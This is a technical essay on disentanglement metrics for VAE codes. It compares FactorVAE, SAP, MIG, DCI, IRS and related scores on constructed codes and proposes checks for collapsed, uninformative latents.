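In *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke say a metric should give a high score to every code that has the property it measures and a low score to every code that lacks it. They tested the beta-VAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI against modularity, and SAP and MIG against compactness. Only MIG met both conditions. They did not analyse IRS.

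DCI fails the first condition when a code has many factors. Suppose there are 11 factors, and each latent has an importance of 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the other ten. Each latent mostly follows one factor, but the ten small entries together contribute more than four fifths of the entropy, which lowers the score to 0.6.

Their counterexample for the second condition involves a latent that has nearly vanished. The code has two factors and two latents, with these importances:

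| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Factor 2 | 0 | 0.09 |

Latent 2 scores only 0.53, but it holds only 9% of the total importance, so the code as a whole scores 0.957. Sepliarskaia and colleagues count this as a failure, which is debatable because the weights are meant to stop nearly unused latents from dominating the average. But the example does show that DCI disentanglement can be close to 1 when the code has almost lost one of its two factors.

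SAP fails because it measures only linear relationships between latents and factors. If a factor is uniform between −1 and 1 and its latent is the factor's 15th power, the latent identifies the factor exactly, but their squared correlation is 93/289, so SAP is 0.32. SAP can also be too high. If a third latent, $g_1^{25}+g_2^{25}$, is added to two latents that each encode one factor, SAP stays high even though the new latent depends on both factors. The reported score is 0.98, and an exact calculation with R² gives 0.90.

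MIG's perfect record depends on a proof that uses exact mutual information, but researchers estimate mutual information with bins. If each latent of code A is the 15th power of its factor, eight of the ten values fall in the two bins next to zero, and MIG with 20 bins is 0.52. The conditions also test MIG only for compactness, so they count a latent that encodes several factors as a success.

Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a score should be at its minimum for a random or fully entangled code, at its maximum for a perfect one, and change in proportion to quality in between. They consider a score that behaves like a step the worst case, because it gives the same value to all models on the same side of the jump. Rotating code A is a simple way to check for this. The table gives the five scores as the angle increases from 0 degrees, where every latent is pure, to 45 degrees, where every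 latent is an even mixture of two factors.

| Rotation | FactorVAE score | SAP with R² | MIG, 20 bins | DCI, Lasso | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 40° | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The FactorVAE score changes in a step as the latents are rotated. At 40 degrees, each latent takes 41% of its variance from the wrong factor, but the score is still perfect because the right latent varies slightly less than its partner in every batch. MIG is too sensitive to small rotations and loses more than half its value in the first 10 degrees. DCI and IRS fall early and then level off at 0.5. Most of these scores would rank two models in the same order if the models differed only in how strongly they mix their factors. But the gap between the models would vary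 greatly from score to score, and any average over the scores depends on the size of those gaps.

Noise also separates the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity and compactness scores should tolerate noise, and that explicitness scores should reflect it. If code A has an encoder variance of 1, its sampled code scores only 0.07 on MIG and 0.29 on SAP. Its FactorVAE score is still roughly 0.8, because the right latent usually varies least when its factor is fixed. By Carbonneau and colleagues' standard, the FactorVAE score therefore does well as a measure of modularity.

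*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) studies identifiability, meaning whether a method recovers the true factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Its experiments use hand-built codes, typically with 1,000 samples of five factors, and average the results over five seeds. They test two of the five scores discussed here, DCI and MIG.

Joshi and colleagues test a code that keeps some of ten independent factors perfectly and drops the rest. They prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many factors the code drops. In their summary, they report perfect disentanglement with nine of the ten factors gone, but they describe the measured DCI curve as declining steadily as factors are dropped.

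The choice of predictor could explain the conflict. The proof assumes that every latent has near-zero importance for predicting a lost factor, which fits raw Lasso weights. With importance shares from a tree-based predictor, the score falls as factors are lost.

Another experiment used random codes that have no connection to the factors. The worst result belongs to the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations. With half as many latents as samples, MCC was 0.83 for pure noise. DCI was close to 0 in large samples and rose moderately when the latents were numerous relative to the samples. The reason is selection. With $m$ latents and $n$ samples, the strongest chance correlation with a factor is about

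$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten latents, that is 0.02 for the usual 10,000 images and 0.21 for 100 images. The effect therefore has little impact on the standard benchmarks, but it matters more in studies with few labels or very wide codes. More samples also remove it, but in practice they do not remove the chance level of IRS.

Extra latents can also raise DCI when the code is informative. Joshi and colleagues mixed all factors linearly into every latent, then added more latents of the same kind. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was as entangled as before. Comparing DCI between studies is therefore risky when their models have different numbers of latents per factor. On MPI3D, for example, Abdi and colleagues use 2.9 latents per factor and Locatello and colleagues use 1.4.

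MIG fully meets none of the four requirements that Joshi and colleagues set, although it was the only score to pass both conditions of Sepliarskaia and colleagues. The two studies test different properties. Joshi and colleagues want a score to stay the same when the factors become correlated, but MIG for a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. They also want a score to stay the same when a code stores a factor more than once, but a compactness score such as MIG must change in that case. Both faults make MIG too low for a good code, which is less harmful when looking for collapsed models than a fault that makes it too high.

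The study leaves out discrete factors and encoders that add noise, but most benchmark factors are discrete and every VAE encoder adds noise. Its results therefore apply to VAEs only to the extent that the mean code behaves like the study's constructed codes.

### IRS and minimality

One score, minimality, does rank models similarly to IRS. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, which proposes minimality, Antonio Almudévar and Alfonso Ortega combined six network designs with six training losses and trained the resulting 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. They compared the rankings by IRS with those by other scores when the factors were independent, when one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated, and when one factor depended on all the others. Minimality correlated strongly with IRS in every setting, while the correlations of some other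 scores changed sign from one setting to another.

The minimality of a latent is the share of its information that concerns its best factor:

$$\hat m_j = \max_i \frac{I(z_j; g_i)}{I(z_j; x)}.$$

The score for a code is the unweighted average over its latents. Like IRS, it uses only each latent's best factor and does not account for factors that no latent follows. The two scores should therefore agree on most models, whether or not any have collapsed.

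Collapse could strengthen the agreement between IRS and minimality, because minimality, like IRS, is a ratio that doesn't depend on how much information a latent holds. In code C the sampled $z_1$ holds only 0.00002 nats, but all of that information is about $g_1$, so its minimality is 1. A latent that records only whether a factor is in the upper or lower half of its range also has a minimality of 1 and an IRS of 1, although it keeps 30% of the information about a ten-valued factor. If heavier regularisation left some of the 36 encoders with a few coarse, single-factor latents, both scores would rise.

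Minimality and IRS score noisy latents differently. A collapsed latent whose mean varies without following any single factor has a minimality near 0 but an IRS of 0.15 or more. A model in which every latent collapsed this way would therefore weaken the correlation between the two scores. Almudévar and Ortega do not discuss collapse, and settling how much it contributed would require comparing both scores with the KL term of each encoder.

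Their second score, sufficiency, divides the information that the best latent holds about a factor by all the information there is about that factor, and averages over factors. On the half-range latent it would be 0.30 for that factor. When the factors were independent, sufficiency was the best predictor of how accurately a random forest could recover a factor from a single latent after training on 1,000 samples. Its correlation with this accuracy also remained stable when the factors became correlated, while the correlations of the other scores dropped sharply. The scores closest to IRS and to usable information are thus different ratios of the same mutual information.

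### When disagreement is legitimate

Much of the disagreement between metrics is reasonable, because some measure modularity and others measure compactness. For example, a code that stores every factor twice scores 1 on DCI disentanglement, which measures modularity, and 0 on MIG, which measures compactness, and both scores are correct. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure different notions that are usually correlated in practice, and they ask researchers to state which notion they mean.

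Differences in definition explain the Shapes3D pair above if duplication is the reason for its low MIG. They don't explain the results of Abdi and colleagues, where the FactorVAE score and IRS rank six models in nearly opposite orders, though both measure modularity. They also don't explain why one version of DCI gives code C a 0 and another gives it a 1, when both are meant to measure the same property. Whether a latent is too faint for a decoder to use is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on how disentanglement is defined.

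The reply also weakens the case for adding the scores up. If the five scores measure different properties, their sum depends on how many scores measure each property. Three measure modularity and two measure compactness, so adding the five ranks weights modularity over compactness by three to two and leaves out how much information the code has kept.

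## Checks that expose an uninformative code

An IRS computed on the mean code does not reveal that a model has collapsed, because the formula leaves out both the encoder's variance and the lost factors. Several quick checks provide this information, though each fails on some kind of code. A researcher who finds that a model has collapsed can retrain it, for instance with a smaller β or with the λ penalty of Vu and colleagues.

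### The KL term of each latent

The most direct check is to average each latent's KL term over all images, which requires no factor labels. An average near zero means that the latent gives the decoder almost no information about the image.

Counting the active latents requires a threshold. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Sunny Duan and colleagues treat a latent as informative if its KL term exceeds 0.01 nats. Bonheme and Grzes instead treat a latent as passive if the encoder's variance stays within 0.1 of 1. By both rules, code A has four active latents with 3.2 nats each, and code B has four with 3.4 nats each. Codes C and D have none, and no latent's KL term in either code exceeds 0.00005 nats.

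The 0.01 threshold is lenient, since identifying a ten-valued factor takes 2.3 nats. In the faint copy of code A with means $0.4\,g_j$ and encoder variance 1, each latent has a KL term of 0.033 nats, so all four count as active, although the variance rule marks them as passive. Comparing the total KL term with the entropy of the factors works better and needs no threshold. The faint copy has a total of 0.13 nats, while identifying its four factors takes 9.2. On MPI3D, a model with a total KL term below 13.9 nats cannot fully encode all seven factors.

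We can conclude much less from a high KL term than from a low one. A latent with a constant mean of 3 and a variance of 1 has a KL term of 4.5 nats and carries no information. A latent may also carry information that has nothing to do with the factors. If the random means of code D had a standard deviation of 1 and the encoder a standard deviation of 0.03, each latent would have a KL term of 3.5 nats, more than in code A.

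### Predicting the factors

A researcher can test whether the code contains information about the factors by training a classifier to predict each factor from the whole code and measuring its accuracy on new images. DCI informativeness works this way. Carbonneau and colleagues found that modularity and compactness can be high even when explicitness is minimal, so a modularity score cannot replace this test.

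The result depends on whether the classifier receives the mean code or the sampled code. The table gives the best possible classifier's average accuracy over the four ten-valued factors.

| Code | Mean code | Sampled code |
|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faint copy of A, scale 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| C, faint trace | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| D, faint noise | 0.10 | 0.10 |

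Random guessing scores 0.10. On the mean code, the faint copy looks as good as code A because a classifier can magnify any pattern, however small. The sampled code removes this advantage, but only with one draw per image, because averaging many draws would recover the mean.

Chance accuracy also varies between data sets. On MPI3D, object size has two values and each joint has 40, and guessing every factor gives an average accuracy of 0.22. Rescaling each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 puts all factors on the same scale. Carbonneau and colleagues also advise reporting each factor separately. Code C averages 0.33 because one factor scores 1.00 and three score 0.10, which is a different fault from all four being hard to predict.

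### Scores at chance level

A score means little unless the researcher knows what an uninformative code would get. The simplest baseline is a code of random numbers, which Joshi and colleagues also include as a control. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports that a random code gets 0.34 on the beta-VAE score and 0.33 on the FactorVAE score, about what guessing among three factors would give, and 0.00 on MIG, DCI disentanglement and completeness.

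The IRS of a random code depends on how the noise is distributed. When Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced a perfect code with uniform noise, IRS fell in proportion to the noise, reaching about 0 for pure noise. With normally distributed noise, the same experiment would have ended at about 0.15, or 0.36 with the percentile version.

Shuffling the factors avoids this choice. The researcher keeps the code, randomly reassigns the factor values among the images, and recomputes the score. The shuffle removes any real relation between the code and the factors, but each latent keeps its own distribution, including its outliers.

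| Code | IRS | IRS after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| B, mixed | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| C, faint trace | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| D, faint noise | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Shuffling exposes code D. It also exposes the latent that is constant except for rare jumps, whose percentile IRS is 0.99 both before and after shuffling. It does not expose code C, because that code does contain a trace of $g_1$. Only a check that accounts for the encoder's noise can reject code C.

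An untrained encoder, the same network with its initial random weights, is a more demanding baseline for IRS. Its outputs depend on the image in an arbitrary way. In a simple model, each latent is a sum of the four factors with normally distributed random weights. A latent's IRS is then its largest absolute weight divided by the sum of its absolute weights, and the code's IRS averages about 0.46. Code B scores only slightly higher, at 0.5. The random mixture keeps all the information about the factors, so codes C and D fall far below it on informativeness. Real untrained networks mix the factors nonlinearly, and their IRS and informativeness would depend on the architecture.

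### Dropping inactive latents before scoring

Some methods remove collapsed latents when computing the score. Unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), from Duan and colleagues, does this without factor labels. It relies on the idea that when VAEs disentangle the same data, they learn nearly the same latents, apart from order and sign, while entangled VAEs each learn different ones.

The researcher trains several models with the same settings and different random seeds, then compares them in pairs. For each pair, a table $R$ holds the strength of the relation between latent $a$ of one model and latent $b$ of the other, measured by Lasso weights or rank correlation. The score for the pair is

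$$\frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{r_b^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{r_a^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the largest entries in a column and a row. The outer sums include only latents with a KL term above 0.01 nats, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the numbers of such latents in the two models. A model's UDR is the median over its pairs.

Two copies of code A score 1. If one model has code A and the other has code B, each latent relates to two others with equal strength, 0.71, and the score is 0.35. For codes C and D, no latents are left, so the formula gives 0/0.

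UDR does not detect partial collapse. If two models both encode only $g_1$, each has one informative latent, and the score is 1 because those latents match. Duan and colleagues call this an explicitness bias, and they report that models that encode fewer factors often score higher than models that encode all of them. They therefore suggest comparing models that have the same number of informative latents. Across 3,600 models trained on dSprites and Shapes3D, UDR's average rank correlation with four scores that use factor labels was 0.54, while those four had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another.

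*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proposed three scores, together called InfoMEC. InfoM measures modularity, InfoE explicitness and InfoC compactness. InfoM starts from the mutual information between each factor and each latent, divided by the factor's entropy. For each latent, it divides the largest of these values by their sum. It then averages these ratios over the latents and rescales the result so that an even mixture of all factors gets 0. InfoC does the same for each factor, comparing its values across the latents. InfoE measures the share of each factor's uncertainty that a linear predictor removes using all the latents.

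Before computing InfoM and InfoC, Hsu and colleagues drop every continuous latent whose range is less than 1/20 of the largest range in the code. This rule is relative, so it keeps a different number of latents than the absolute thresholds do.

| Rule for keeping a latent | Code A | Faint copy, scale 0.4 | Code C | Code D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL term above 0.01 nats (UDR) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder variance not close to 1 (Bonheme and Grzes) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
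| Variance of the mean at least 0.05 (FactorVAE score) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Range at least 1/20 of the largest (InfoMEC) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the mean above 0 (IRS in disentanglement_lib) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A rule that drops latents whose range is small relative to the largest works when only some latents have collapsed. If one latent runs from −1 to 1 and the others are noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise has a range of about 0.08 and the rule removes it. The rule fails when every latent has a small range, because there is no large range to compare them with.

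Code C therefore has an InfoM of 1. Code D's InfoM depends on how the program estimates mutual information. If the estimation errors scatter evenly around zero and the program replaces negative estimates with 0, a few small positive entries remain in each column, and the InfoM of pure noise is about 0.65. InfoE corrects these misleading scores, giving 0.25 for code C and about 0 for code D. On the mean code, however, InfoE has the same weakness as any other predictor, and the faint copy of code A gets 1 on all three scores.

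The results of Hsu and colleagues show why these scores should be reported together. On MPI3D, their autoencoder, which restricts each latent to ten learned values, had a higher InfoM than a plain autoencoder (0.61 against 0.37) but a lower InfoE (0.63 against 0.72). A random forest recovered slightly more from their model's code (0.85 against 0.83), so the information was present in a less linear form. They also compared only autoencoders with near-perfect reconstructions, a filter that needs no labels and would exclude codes C and D. *Tripod* (2024), a later method, also reports all three InfoMEC scores and all three DCI scores.

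### IRS on the sampled code

IRS itself can take the encoder's noise into account if it uses the sampled code. In code C the first latent becomes

$$z_1 = 0.01\,g_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Fixing $g_1$ at 1 moves the latent's average by only 0.01, so the latent scores about the same as the other three, which are pure noise. Code C's IRS falls from 1 to the chance level of about 0.15.

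| Code | IRS, mean code | IRS, sampled code (maximum) | IRS, sampled code (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| B, mixed | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Faint copy of A, scale 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C, faint trace | 1 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| D, faint noise | 0.15 (0.36 with the percentile) | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Codes A and B now rank above C and D. Code A loses a little of its score because its encoder has a standard deviation of 0.03, which moves each latent by up to about 0.1 when its factor is fixed.

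Sampling can make IRS too low for a healthy model with spare latents. In the mean code, a collapsed latent barely moves, so it has almost no weight in the IRS average. In the sampled code, it moves by up to 4.0, while an active latent of code A moves by only 1.1. If code A had four collapsed latents besides its four good ones, the collapsed latents would get most of the weight and the IRS would be about 0.31. Researchers therefore have to remove latents with a low KL term before computing the score, which brings it back to 0.91.

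### A combined rule

The checks fail on different codes, so a rule that combines them is stricter than any one alone. One possible rule has three steps:

1. Drop every latent with a KL term of 0.01 nats or less. If none remain, report no IRS.
2. Predict each factor from one sampled code per image, rescale the accuracy so that chance is 0, and average over the factors. If the result is below 0.5, report no IRS.
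3. Otherwise compute IRS on the sampled values of the remaining latents, and report it beside the informativeness and the IRS after shuffling.

| Code | Latents kept | Informativeness | IRS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | report |
| B, mixed | 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | report |
| A with three latents collapsed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | withhold |
| Faint copy of A, scale 0.4 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | withhold |
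| C, faint trace | 0 | 0 | none | withhold |
| D, faint noise | 0 | 0 | none | withhold |

The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. A code that perfectly keeps two of the four factors passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.6. Carbonneau and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for MIG-sup, a variant of MIG that compares factors within each latent. A code's score can change greatly with the threshold for counting a latent as meaningful, and they see no objective way to set that threshold. Weighting latents by importance, as DCI does, would avoid a sharp cut-off, but when all latents are faint the weights are as uninformative as those of IRS.

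An absolute threshold can also wrongly reject an encoder whose outputs are small. The encoder that outputs $0.25\,g_j$ with almost no noise fails the variance threshold of the FactorVAE score. It passes the combined rule because the KL term depends on the encoder's noise, not only on the means. With a standard deviation of 0.001, each latent has a KL term of 6.4 nats. An encoder that outputs a single value without noise, such as a plain autoencoder, has no KL term. Adding noise of variance 1 to its output would be wrong, since the decoder never receives such noise, and would cut the accuracy for $0.25\,g_j$ from 1 to 0.12. For these encoders the researcher should test the output itself.

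The rule also needs labels. In tests with artificial codes, Carbonneau and colleagues found that 1,000 labelled examples were enough for a fair estimate of most metrics, so checking informativeness need not take many labels. IRS, however, requires labels for every factor that affects the latents. When they measured only some of the eight factors behind a perfect code, IRS fell although the code had not changed. Without labels, a researcher can still use the KL terms, the reconstruction error and UDR, but none of these shows which factors the code has kept.

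### Ranking by several scores

A common alternative to a cut-off is to average a model's ranks on several scores. Ioannis Ziogas and colleagues do this with four scores, including IRS and DCI informativeness, in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, a study of codes for speech.

The team left the modularity score out of that ranking because of its high chance level, but their tests found a high chance level for IRS too. They measured chance by shifting the factor labels along the data so that labels and codes no longer matched, and by scoring codes of normally distributed noise. Some models in the comparison scored no better than chance on IRS. The team kept IRS in the ranking because it was the only score based on interventions. DCI disentanglement rose with the number of latents for random codes, so they also scored the large speech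 models after reducing those models' codes to the size of their own model's code. For wav2vec2, a speech model with 768 latents, this lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.892 to 0.383 on simulated speech, although the reduction also remixes the latents, which may account for part of the drop.

On the same data, time-contrastive learning, which trains a network to predict a frame's position in time, had the highest IRS of 16 models (0.632) and the lowest informativeness (0.538). Eleven of the others had an IRS between 0.43 and 0.49, not far above the 0.36 that the percentile version of IRS gives normally distributed noise. Averaging ranks reduces the effect of a misleading IRS, but ranking first on IRS can still offset ranking last on informativeness. A cut-off on informativeness would prevent this.

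The choice of scores also affects how models rank. Ziogas and colleagues rescored seven models under ten altered conditions, such as wrong labels, correlated factors and added noise latents. One version of their model came first in eight of the ten conditions with the four chosen scores, but sixth when they averaged all their disentanglement scores.

### Choosing scores by purpose

Carbonneau and colleagues advise choosing a metric based on how the code will be used. If a user adjusts latents by hand to generate images or speech, each latent should change its factor in one consistent direction, even if the relation is curved. Someone who expects a linear relation should use a score that penalises curved ones, such as SAP or DCI with Lasso.

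They recommend measuring compactness only when each factor is naturally a single number. A speaker's identity combines pitch, speech rate and many other properties that even experts cannot list, and a light source has a position, direction, colour and intensity. For such factors they prefer modularity, because it measures whether a known group of latents holds the factor and nothing else.

Carbonneau and colleagues urge great caution with all scores that fix or change factors, including IRS and the FactorVAE score. These scores need many labelled images and depend on how the researcher bins continuous factors. They also don't produce a factor-by-latent table that would help a developer find the fault in a model. For any metric that involves random sampling, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend running it several times on the same code and reporting the average and standard deviation.
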